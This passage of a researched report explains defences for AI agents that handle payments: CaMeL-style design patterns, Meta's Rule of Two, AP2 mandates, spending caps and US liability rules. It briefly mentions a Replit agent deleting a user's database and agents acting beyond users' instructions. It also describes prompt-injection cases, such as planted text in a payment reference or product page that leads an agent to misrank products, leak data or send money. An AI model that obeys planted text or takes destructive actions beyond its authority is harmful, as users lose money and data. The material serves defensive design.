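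If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, so it fails open, like CrewAI's missing sandbox. Its labels can also be too strict. Once an agent reads an untrusted item, everything it does for the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that item. Microsoft is asking developers whether to change both behaviours. Its announcements don't report how many tasks agents can still finish with the checks on.

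### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one example of a broader approach in which untrusted content that an agent has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that follow this principle.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results | The ability to respond to what it finds |
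| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email | The ability to change its plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
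| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads untrusted text, and the planner handles the results without seeing them | Corrupt the results | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Corrupt data in ways the rules permit | Steps that the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first action, but not the reply | Details of the request that would have improved the reply |

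The researchers compare several designs for an assistant that finds all the tax documents on a computer and moves them to one folder. If the assistant has a full shell, any file it reads could make it run harmful code. Asking the user to approve each command would be tedious, and an attacker could make a harmful command look innocent. Limiting the assistant to a fixed list of actions would be safe, but would lose most of the benefit of a model that can recognise a tax document.

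Map-reduce is the best pattern for sorting tax files. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it concerns tax. A controller then moves the files without access to their contents. At worst, a malicious file can get itself moved to the wrong folder.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs and adding sandboxes and user confirmation where possible. Since they wrote this in 2025, consumer products have instead moved toward general-purpose agents. Muse and Dots are useful largely because they can take on almost any errand, including ones where the next step depends on a web page they haven't read yet.

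### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test that doesn't prescribe a design. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers actions such as deleting a folder or making a payment.

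Developers can choose which property to give up. A travel assistant can search the web and use a customer's personal details (A and B) if a person confirms each booking. A research assistant can browse freely and fill in forms (A and C) if it runs in a sandbox without the user's logins. A company's coding agent can change internal systems (B and C) if software filters out text from unknown authors. An agent can also change which property it gives up during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens private files.

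The Rule of Two is easier to apply than CaMeL because it needs no interpreter and no tags on data, but it is also cruder. Under the rule, an agent that may read strangers' emails and reply to them must either have everything it sends supervised or lose a feature. CaMeL could let it reply without asking when the data involved came from approved sources.

Meta warns that the rule covers only the most serious consequences of prompt injection, not an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. The Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database could well have satisfied the rule, since it could access and change sensitive data, but no outside text seems to have been involved.

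Personal agents that read email, know their user's private details and make purchases have all three properties, so under Meta's rule they need supervision, such as Muse's confirmation prompts. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and suggests that other AI models might eventually take over some supervision. Automation avoids human fatigue, but an automated check can still miss dangerous actions, as Anthropic's classifier did in 11% of cases in the experiment with paid testers.

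## Limiting what an agent can pay

Before money leaves an account, the payment system must check that the user authorised the payee, amount and purpose. A login shows only that the person or program using the account has the right password, code or device. That used to be enough, because the customer who logged in normally made the payment too. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* points out that today's payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website.

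When an agent uses a bank account, a valid login does not show that the user approved the payment. If J. Marsh's payment reference led an agent to send him $600, the bank would see a correct login and a well-formed payment to a real account, but it would have no record that the user had asked only for a summary. The user may also be unavailable to confirm the payment. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in, notes that people may give an agent their consent in advance and the agent may act on it later.

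A payment mandate is meant to supply the missing record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. It carries a digital signature, which is a value computed from the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record was signed with that secret key and hasn't changed since.

### A payment mandate, step by step

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies (PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*). Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance and released version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while its user is away (Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in a transaction as a potential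 attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking.

Suppose a user wants a pair of gold trainers for no more than $200 and won't be around when they go on sale. The purchase has six steps:

1. The agent drafts two records. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable items and shops, and the payment mandate limits the amount and the payee.
2. A trusted screen, which no language model controls, shows both records to the user. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them. The records include the agent's public key, so another program can't use them.
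3. The agent finds the trainers. The shop draws up an order with the item and price, and signs it.
4. The agent fills in a second pair of records with the actual purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's order, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order.
5. The company that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's limits. The card network may check it too. If the payment passes, the wallet releases a payment token for this purchase.
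6. The shop checks the purchase against its own order and the user's limits, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order. Both return signed receipts.

This is a simplified version of the sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, with amounts in cents:

```json
{
  "approved_by_user": {
    "amount_range": {"currency": "USD", "max": 20000},
    "allowed_payees": ["Demo Merchant"],
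    "valid_for_minutes": 60
  },
  "filled_in_by_agent": {
    "payee": "Demo Merchant",
    "payment_amount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": 19900},
    "transaction_id": "hash of the shop's order"
  }
}
```

The agent is paying $199 to a permitted shop within the hour, so the payment goes through. It fails if the agent changes any of the important fields:

| What the agent changes | Why the payment fails |
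|---|---|
| The user's limit, from $200 to $2,000 | The signature on the user's record no longer matches |
| The payment, from $199 to $250 | The amount is over the user's limit |
| The payee | The new payee is not on the user's list |
| The item | The new item is not on the user's list |
| The shop's order, after the shop has signed it | The hash no longer matches |

If a company's software doesn't recognise a type of limit, the company must also refuse the payment, and may then ask the user to approve the final order directly. AP2 therefore fails closed here, unlike CrewAI when its sandbox is missing. If the user is present from the start, the process is shorter because they can see and sign the finished order. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* notes that an ordinary online checkout would often work as well in that case.

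In one of AP2's two models, the "user's signature" comes from the company that provides the agent, which shows the user the record and signs it with the company's own key. Shops and banks then have to trust that company to get the user's approval and to keep the key away from the agent.

AP2's protection against reusing a mandate is also weaker than its other protections. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse a mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, but wallets and card networks are permitted, not required, to refuse overlapping payments. If the agent's software breaks the rule and nobody else checks, a $200 mandate could pay for several $200 orders. AP2 suggests having ordinary code check each record before the agent's key signs it.

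The documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program wrote a limit in cents and another read it as dollars, the limit would be a hundred times too high. A wrong unit is also the suspected cause of Lobstar Wilde's overpayment.

Little is known about how AP2 works in practice. As of July 28, 2026, the website-analysis company Lumar classed it as in early pilots, with no verified production use by a third party.

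### What other payment schemes verify

Several payment and technology companies have their own schemes for agents, which verify quite different things.

| Scheme | What it mainly verifies | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The purchase fits limits that the user approved | A signature by the user or the agent's provider |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard has verified the agent and, with Verifiable Intent, the user approved the purchase or its limits | Agent registration and a signed record of the user's instructions |
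| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A Visa-approved agent sent the request | The agent's signature |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | The payment fits one shop, a maximum amount and an expiry time | Limits on the payment token |
| American Express's agent programme | An identified agent sent the request | The agent's signature |

Visa designed its protocol to help shops distinguish legitimate agents from malicious bots. The agent signs each request it sends to a shop's website. The shop uses the agent's public key to confirm that the request is authentic and unaltered (Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*). It also checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Each request includes a unique code, so an attacker can't record a request and resend it (Cloudflare's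 *Securing agentic commerce*).

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* says a shop has to determine whether an agent is legitimate, whether it acts for a particular authenticated user, and whether it has valid instructions to buy. An agent's signature on its request is much better evidence that the agent is legitimate than that its instructions are valid. Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration* notes that the data about the customer and the payment are signed with the same key as the agent's request. An approved agent that had followed a planted instruction could therefore still produce valid signatures.

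Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, goes further. According to Mastercard, it accepts only verified agents and can give the shop the basket's contents, the spending limit and how long the instructions are valid. The company planned to offer it to all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season (PaymentsJournal's *Mastercard Upgrades Agentic Commerce Platform Ahead of the Holidays*). In March 2026 it announced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. This links the cardholder's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase in a tamper-resistant record. Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay in the following months, according to Fourez's *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026).

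Verifiable Intent and AP2 do similar jobs and can work together. Google and Mastercard have contributed them to the FIDO Alliance, whose payments group is using them as a starting point for common specifications. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group, so the big card networks may eventually agree on how to record a user's consent.

OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. Under the protocol, an agent can use each payment token only at the shop it was issued for and only up to a maximum amount. But the shop relies on the chat application to get the user's confirmation. According to Digital Transactions, American Express plans to use Web Bot Auth, the system for signing web requests that Visa built its protocol on. Web Bot Auth identifies the agent but doesn't show what the customer asked it to buy.

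### What signatures cannot fix

A signature shows that a record hasn't changed since it was signed, but the record may have been wrong from the start. In AP2 the agent drafts the mandate, and the protocol doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. Suppose a user asks for the best headphones under $200, and text planted on a product page makes the agent rank an inferior pair first. The user sees a real product at its real price and approves it. Every later check succeeds, because the user did authorise that purchase.

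*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) demonstrated this with a working AP2 shopping agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One attack manipulated the agent's ranking of products, and another extracted users' private data. Simple planted prompts worked reliably in the tests. The tests covered only one model and a version of AP2 older than 0.2, but the newer version doesn't prevent either attack. It relies on the user's limits to cap the loss from a manipulated choice of product, and those limits don't protect private data.

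The shop's signature has a similar weakness. It proves that the shop offered this item at this price, but not that the shop is honest. The website that sold agents a fake $3 developer licence could have signed an accurate order for it.

A broad mandate can be abused even if no deception was involved in granting it. If a user authorises up to $500 for office supplies from any shop, an attacker who can influence the agent can have it buy overpriced paper from the attacker's own shop without breaking any of the user's limits. AP2 correctly describes the worst-case loss as "strictly bounded", but the bound is whatever the user set, which in this example is $500.

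Purpose is harder to put in a mandate than payee or amount. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily enforce the price limit. But the standard limits on a purchase cover only which shops the agent may use and which product codes it may buy, so they don't cover "close to the main stage". Someone would have to define a new type of limit for seat positions, or the user would have to trust the agent's judgement. AP2 also lets a shop that is unsure about such a request bring the user back to confirm it.

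### Weaknesses between layers

Each part of a payment can work as designed and still pass on damage from another part. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agents that trade and pay, identify 12 ways in which a failure in one layer of a system causes harm in another. They consider four of them the most immediate risks:

- Planted text makes the model request a payment.
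- A tool gives the model false data, such as a wrong price, and the model bases its decision on it.
- A tool changes the payment after the model has made the right decision.
- A malicious software component silently alters transactions.

False data and altered payments need different defences. Checking a price against a second source can show that the price is false. But if the model correctly decides to pay a colleague 60.00 and a compromised tool then replaces the colleague's account number, neither better data nor a model that resists prompt injection will help. Someone has to compare the payment the user approved with the one that reaches the bank. Mao and colleagues therefore recommend locking the payment's details from start to finish and keeping the keys that authorise payments away from the model.

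They compare eight protocols and interfaces, including AP2, and find that none covers all five of their areas of risk. The payment protocols generally leave the manipulation of the model itself outside their scope. (The "ACP" in this comparison is a cryptocurrency protocol, not OpenAI and Stripe's.)

The survey is a good guide to where damage can spread, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. Mao and colleagues call two of the 12 routes speculative. They focus on blockchain payments and automated purchases of online services, and largely leave ordinary cards and bank transfers, which carry most people's money, to future work.

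They also warn that losses can build up from small transactions that each look acceptable. A simple mandate, which checks each payment separately, may miss these losses.

### Caps, approved payees, delays and alerts

The user needs a cap on total spending for each day, month or task as well as a cap on each payment, because an agent that can spend $50 at a time can spend $5,000 in 100 payments. An AP2 mandate for repeated purchases can limit how often the agent pays, how many payments it makes, and the total amount. For example, it could allow 12 monthly payments that add up to no more than $1,000. The company enforcing the mandate has to keep a running total, because no single payment shows how much the agent has already spent.

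Caps for each payee have a similar gap. If an agent can send $200 to each payee, going from one payee to five raises its total from $200 to $1,000, even though the cap stays the same. According to its documentation, the payment company Dakota addresses this by requiring an overall limit whenever a user adds a payee to such a rule.

A list of approved payees can stop payments that a cap would allow. The fake developer licence cost only $3, but the site selling it wouldn't have been on a sensible list. The list should identify accounts, not just names, and the agent must not be able to add to it. At the second bank described earlier, the assistant could add payees, so a list there would have protected customers only if they had to approve each new entry. A list is less useful when it includes a large marketplace, because the marketplace is the payee no matter who the seller is. A list also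 prevents the agent from buying more cheaply from a shop the user has never heard of.

A bank can delay the first payment to a new payee, perhaps by a day, to give the user time to cancel it. This is most valuable for instant transfers and cryptocurrency, which are hard to reverse. But a delay also prevents some purchases that people want agents to make quickly. Google promotes AP2's new mode with the example of buying limited tickets as soon as they go on sale, and these could sell out during the delay.

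Delays work only if the user hears about the payment. The alert should come directly from the bank or card company, not through the agent. Email alerts aren't much safer if the agent can delete email. AP2 recommends notifying users even when the agent acts alone, giving them a way to manage active mandates, and making mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol* argues that AP2 has no way to revoke an agent's authority while the agent is running, so a compromised agent can continue until someone notices. BIAN, a banking standards group, is promoting its own protocol and uses terms from an older version of AP2, but its concern is still reasonable. An attacker has far less time to exploit a mandate that lasts an hour than one that lasts a month and is hard to cancel.

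### Confirmation on a separate screen

For larger or unusual payments, the user can approve each one. The approval is useful only if the screen shows the payment that will actually take place. Suppose a deceived agent asks for approval in its chat window, while the bank also shows the payment on its own screen:

```text
Agent's chat window:  Pay your electricity bill?

Bank's own screen:    Pay $600.00 to R. Doyle
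                      New payee, account ending 4471
```

The model wrote the chat message, but the bank's software filled in its screen with details from the payment itself. A user who sees only the chat has no reason to refuse the payment, whereas the problem is obvious on the bank's screen.

The approval also has to apply only to those details. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* describes dynamic linking, a requirement in modern payment systems that ties the customer's authentication to the details of the transaction. If a program changes the payee or amount afterwards, the approval is no longer valid. A one-time code that only proves the customer is present isn't tied to those details, so an agent could ask for a code to pay the electricity company and use it to pay R. Doyle.

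The agent must also be unable to operate the confirmation screen. An agent that controls the user's browser could click a confirmation button there, so approval in the bank's app on the user's phone is safer, as long as the agent can't operate the phone too. AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run the confirmation screen, but it does allow the screen to be an ordinary part of the agent's own app. This is convenient, but a flaw in the app could affect both the agent and the screen.

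Confirming payments on a separate screen doesn't fix the inattention found in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. People who confirm 20 small payments a day probably won't read each one carefully. It makes more sense to allow small payments to known payees without confirmation, under a cap, and require confirmation only for new payees and large amounts.

### What a cap saves and what it costs

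Suppose an agent can make payments from an account with an $8,000 balance. Without a cap, one bad instruction or mistake puts all $8,000 at risk, and the money could be gone before the user sees an alert. With a cap of $200 a day, the most the agent can lose is:

the smaller of the balance and (daily cap × days until someone stops the agent)

If the user notices after three days, the loss is at most 3 × $200 = $600, or 7.5% of the balance. The result depends heavily on how quickly someone notices:

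| When the user stops the agent | Largest loss with a $200 daily cap |
|---|---|
| The first day | $200 |
| After 3 days | $600 |
| After 30 days | $6,000 |
| After 40 days or more | $8,000 |

A user who took as long to notice as Anthropic did with the false police tip would lose the whole balance despite the cap, so prompt alerts matter as much as a low limit. The calculation also assumes that the cap covers every way the agent can pay, that the agent can't raise it, and that no new money arrives in the account. If the cap resets at midnight, a 72-hour period can include parts of four calendar days, and the loss could reach $800.

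The cap's main drawback is that the agent can't finish some legitimate tasks alone. It can buy groceries but not a $350 flight, and if the fare drops while the user is asleep, the cheap seat may be gone by morning. The cap would often stop the agent, since the average purchase through Meta's Muse is over $200. A lower cap would further reduce the possible loss but interrupt the user more often.

A frustrated user may raise the cap to $1,000 to buy the flight and forget to lower it, which increases the possible three-day loss from $600 to $3,000. It is safer to leave the cap alone and approve the flight separately on the bank's own screen, because that adds only $350 to the possible loss.

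## Bank restrictions and who bears the loss

A $200 daily cap can limit a three-day loss to $600. In the United States, who bears that loss depends on a federal regulation much older than AI agents and on the customer's agreement with the bank. In autumn 2026, several of the largest US banks restricted outside agents' access to accounts, then changed their agreements to make customers responsible for what those agents do.

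### The restrictions of autumn 2026

On September 24, about two weeks after Meta released Muse, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose customers' card details and weaken payment security. The banks feared that use of these agents would outpace consumer protections and industry standards (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

In October the banks shifted their attention from agents' purchases to agents' access to accounts. Drawing partly on the Financial Times, Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America told CNBC on October 14 that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits. JPMorgan Chase announced on its quarterly results call that it would block agents from client accounts because "rogue agents" could number in the thousands. Citi said it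 did not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), by October 19 four of the biggest US banks would turn away a customer who gave an agent a login.

Some of these restrictions may be temporary. JPMorgan will block outside agents until it finishes building its own tools to protect customers. Bank of America will keep its limits while it works out who is liable for payments that an agent authorises. It also wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, and is working with agent makers so that customers can trace funds an agent has moved.

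Axios reported on unvetted agents in customers' accounts on October 22. It called the agents "unauthorized", by which it generally meant that the bank had not approved them. Mills wrote that in most cases the customer had given the agent a login and permission to use it, which broke most banks' rules. She told CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that this would be true in "a lot of cases".

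The evidence for the more alarming cases is weaker. Unnamed sources told Mills that some agents had contacted banks' call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Her report doesn't give the number of cases or the amount of money lost. Her sources also said that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. A surprising transfer may therefore come from an agent that is out of control, or from one carrying out a request that the bank never saw.

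Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, according to sources familiar with the decision. Its spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". A bank can block agents before any have caused trouble, so the block is not evidence of an incident there.

On October 28, TechRadar reported that Bank of America was telling customers to stop sharing their banking passwords with agents (Collins, 2026, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*). A Chase spokesperson had given similar advice in comments to Axios.

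### Security and idle deposits

The banks' security argument is strongest when an agent has the customer's full login. Banks struggle to tell agents from people, and one agent from another, so they can't easily admit a well-tested agent and refuse an unreliable one, or let an agent pay the electricity bill but not send money to a stranger. Blocking every agent they can detect is crude, but it doesn't require them to judge what each user wanted. This caution is reasonable because even the best models sometimes follow malicious instructions planted in the text they read. Banks are also planning for the aftermath of a serious incident, when they would have to secure accounts and restore customers' access quickly.

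But the banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, Albu reports. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo (unrelated to Apollo Research) estimated the potential cost to banks. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could automatically move spare cash to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

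Banks in Europe earn more than $100 billion a year from deposits, according to McKinsey's *The end of inertia*. McKinsey estimates that if 10–20% of consumers let agents move their cash, banks' net interest margins (roughly the gap between what they earn on loans and what they pay for funds) could fall by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Few consumers have yet had the chance to use agents this way.

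The same figures give customers a reason to let agents use their accounts. Someone with $10,000 in a checking account at 0.1% earns $10 a year. The money would earn $330 at 3.3% and $500 at 5%. Many people never move their money themselves, but an agent could keep checking rates and moving it for them. The gain doesn't justify much risk, however. At 3.3%, the customer gains $320 a year, and a 3.2% annual chance of the agent losing the whole $10,000 would cancel that out.

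Agent makers have a commercial interest too, because an assistant that can act on what it finds is worth more than one that leaves that to the user. Several bank executives conceded to Mills that customers will want to use agents and that banks need to find a middle ground.

For now, the compromise is read-only access. Most banks allow it or are moving towards it, and they already grant it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. Citi lets customers share account information through certain open banking providers, companies that pass bank data to other services with the customer's consent. An agent with this access can report that a customer is losing $320 a year in interest, but the customer has to open a new account and move the money.

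Read-only access is a sensible security measure, but it also protects the banks' deposits, because many customers who receive such a report will do nothing. Offering it therefore doesn't show how much banks are motivated by security and how much by keeping deposits. Their next decisions about access will be more informative. An agent that could transfer only capped amounts, and only between accounts in the customer's own name, would be far less dangerous than one with a full login. If a bank let agents make purchases but refused these transfers, the refusal would be hard to justify on security grounds alone.

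Albu also cites Apollo's economist, who argues that losing the cheap deposits that fund bank lending could affect the whole financial system. This may be a reason to worry about agents that work well, but it has nothing to do with whether they are safe for their users.

### What Regulation E covers

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, is the main protection for US consumers when money leaves their accounts electronically. It covers debit card payments and most transfers made through a bank's website or app. It limits a customer's losses only when a transfer is unauthorised, so most disputes about agents will depend on what "unauthorised" means.

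Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no "actual authority" to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

An exception covers a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, which is a card, code or other means of getting into an account, such as a username and password. If a customer gives a relative her password to pay one bill, and he also sends himself $600, the regulation does not treat the $600 as an unauthorised transfer. Under its official commentary, the customer is fully liable even though the relative exceeded his authority.

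The exception ends when the customer notifies the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised. Suppose an agent with the customer's password sends $600 to the wrong account on Wednesday. On Thursday the customer tells the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers, but the agent sends another $600 on Friday. If the exception covers agents, the customer bears Wednesday's loss but has a good claim to recover Friday's. Telling the agent to stop, or deleting its app, would not count as notice to the bank. The customer should also change the password to prevent further transfers.

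The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents large US retail banks, argues in a white paper that the exception may cover agents, so the limits on liability may not apply when a customer has given an agent payment credentials (CBA). The association's head of policy makes the same argument about shopping agents in Backbase's *AI in banking*. The association's members would benefit from this reading, but the example of the relative with the password shows that it has a solid basis in the regulation.

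The exception, however, refers to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. With a service such as Muse, a bank can argue that the customer furnished the password to Meta, the company that runs it. That argument is weaker for an agent that runs on the customer's own computer. The bank could instead argue that the customer initiated the payment using a tool, so no other person was involved and the transfer was not unauthorised.

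#### Limits on the customer's loss

If a transfer is unauthorised, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly the customer reports it. When someone has used a lost or stolen access device, the limits are:

| When the customer tells the bank | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later than that, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows an unauthorised transfer | $500 |
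| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for the earlier period, plus any later transfers that the bank can show a report within the 60 days would have prevented |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Banks’ responsibility for scams* describes a $50 limit on losses for people who promptly report that someone has stolen access to their account.

A customer under the second limit can lose less than $500. Suppose a thief takes $600 before the customer learns of the theft and another $300 five business days afterwards, and the customer reports both the day after the second theft. If the bank can show that a report within two business days would have prevented the second theft, the customer loses $50 of the first $600 plus the $300, or $350 in total. The bank must bear the remaining $550.

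Under the official commentary, a bank can't raise these limits because a customer was negligent, even if they wrote their PIN on the card. A bank therefore can't refuse to refund an agent's payment on the grounds that the customer was foolish to trust the agent. It has to show that the payment was authorised or that an exception applies, and in court the Act puts the burden of proof on the bank.

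The Act also bars any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under the Act, so a bank can offer customers more protection than the law requires, but not less.

Regulation E does not cover business accounts and generally excludes wire transfers between banks. How far the Act protects people when a thief starts a wire online is disputed. The CFPB describes a lawsuit in which New York State alleges that Citibank failed to respond adequately when customers promptly reported such thefts. Separate federal rules for credit cards limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone who has the cardholder's authority does not count as unauthorised.

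### Three ways to lose $600

Under the regulation, who bears the loss depends on how the agent lost the money. In each of these cases, a customer has given an agent the password to a personal checking account, and $600 has gone to someone who should not have it.

#### The agent makes a mistake

If the customer asks the agent to pay a plumber $60 and it pays $600, the customer will probably bear the loss. If the agent's maker counts as a person with the customer's password, the maker exceeded its authority, like the relative who paid himself. If the agent is only the customer's tool, the customer made the payment. The plumber may return the difference, and the customer may have a claim against the company that made the agent, but Regulation E doesn't require either of them to pay.

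A payment mandate would help the customer prove that the limit was $60. But the exception applies even if the customer proves that the agent exceeded its authority, so the mandate protects the customer mainly if a wallet or bank checks it and stops the payment.

#### Planted text deceives the agent

If an agent reads an instruction that J. Marsh put in a payment reference and sends him $600, the customer can argue that Marsh initiated the transfer. The customer can add that Marsh had no authority to do so, that nobody gave him a password, and that the customer gained nothing. The bank can reply that the agent initiated the transfer, using the access the customer had given it.

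Under Regulation E's official commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if someone obtained the access device by fraud. The customer would therefore be protected if Marsh had tricked them into revealing the password and then used it himself, but generally not if he had tricked them into sending him the money. Marsh's case matches neither example, because he deceived the software between him and the customer without obtaining the password or persuading the customer of anything.

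The customer's argument may be stronger if the agent runs on the customer's own computer, because no company then has the password, which makes the exception harder to apply. The regulation's text doesn't settle the question, and a bank that can point to the customer's agreement and a correct login is unlikely to accept the argument.

#### A thief steals the login from the agent

The customer's case is strongest when a criminal breaks into the agent's systems, copies the password and sends himself $600. The thief is not the customer and has no authority to make the transfer, and the customer receives no benefit from it. The exception covers the person who was given the access device, and the customer gave it to the agent's maker, not to the thief.

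If the customer reports the theft within two business days of learning about it, the loss should therefore be at most $50. But it is hard to prove what happened, because the bank may see only a correct login. If the thief used the customer's own agent to send the money instead of copying the password, the outcome would be as uncertain as in the planted-text case.

### What the new agreements say

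The banks rewrote their terms in quick succession. JPMorgan and Bank of America changed theirs first, followed by PNC and Citizens, then Citi in the third week of November, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24.

Citi (2026) added a section on outside agents to its online user agreement. The bank's summary of changes in Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) is less severe:

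| Issue | Citi | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | Citi will treat them as authorised by the customer | The bank may treat requests as if they came directly from the customer |
| Errors and excess of authority | The customer is responsible, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law" | The customer has responsibilities for managing the agent's access |
| A login that leaks from the agent | Citi will treat anything done with it as authorised by the customer | The summary does not mention leaked logins |
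| Personal data | The customer authorises Citi to disclose it to the agent, and Citi's privacy notice does not apply there | The customer authorises the bank to share what the service needs, and the agent provider's privacy terms apply |
| Blocking agents | Citi may do so at any time without notice | The bank may restrict or block certain agents |

In October, Citi said it did not allow outside agents to log in. Its November terms only caution customers against using them, then explain who is responsible if they do. The change makes sense if Citi can't detect every agent, but it also means the bank can block an agent when it notices one and hold the customer responsible when it doesn't.

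Much of this was already in Citi's rules. Under an earlier version of its terms, which had no section on AI, any access with valid codes counted as "duly authorized", and the bank would carry out instructions no matter who used the codes (Citi's *TERMS & CONDITIONS*). The new section also makes the customer responsible for monitoring the agent, and states that the bank has no obligation to investigate whether an agent's action was valid, even if the action conflicts with the customer's instructions.

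Regulation E limits the effect of these terms. When the agent makes a mistake, Citi's terms probably lead to the same result as the regulation. But if a thief steals the password from the agent, the regulation appears to treat the transfer as unauthorised, while Citi's clause on leaked logins treats it as authorised. Consumers can't waive the Act's protections, so that clause probably can't raise their share of the loss above the legal limits. It has more effect on the small business accounts that the agreement also covers, because those protections don't apply to them.

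The statement about investigations has a similar problem. If a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer in time, Regulation E requires the bank to investigate, generally within ten business days, or within 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. Citi's wording could mean only that it won't check an agent's authority before carrying out an instruction, which would be easier to defend. But a customer who reads it after a theft could conclude that reporting the loss is pointless, and a delay could cost them far more than $50.

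Wells Fargo's use of "may" lets it refund a customer or refuse. The bank also makes customers responsible for what other people do with access the customer has given them, including through Wells Fargo's own AI tools. Citi's new section doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi provides, so a customer who lost money through Citi's assistant would have a better argument than one who used an outside agent.

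Courts may take a long time to clarify any of this. The March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) sends most disputes to arbitration, a private process that rarely produces a public ruling that later customers can rely on. That version predates the bank's change of terms, and its table of contents lists no section on AI agents. In Backbase's article, the Consumer Bankers Association's head of policy expects many consumer AI tools to have arbitration clauses too. He also doubts that their makers have built the customer service needed to fix a bad payment, so customers will turn to the bank whatever its agreement says.

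The trading company Robinhood accepts agents but limits how much they can lose. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Robinhood keeps an agent's money in a separate account, lets the customer set hard spending limits, and provides a button that shuts the agent off. Its terms still make the customer assume "all risk" for the agent's orders. This is harsh, but a customer who puts $500 in the separate account knows roughly how much is at stake. Citi's rule, by contrast, applies to a login that may give access to everything the customer has with the bank.

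### Regulators and purchase protection

In October regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, Albu reports. Officials also thought the law might need to be clearer about how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong. Wall Street executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid rise in people using agents for financial transactions, according to a person familiar with the discussions. The Fed declined to comment.

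By December, regulators were examining whether banks' new terms unfairly tried to hold customers liable, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

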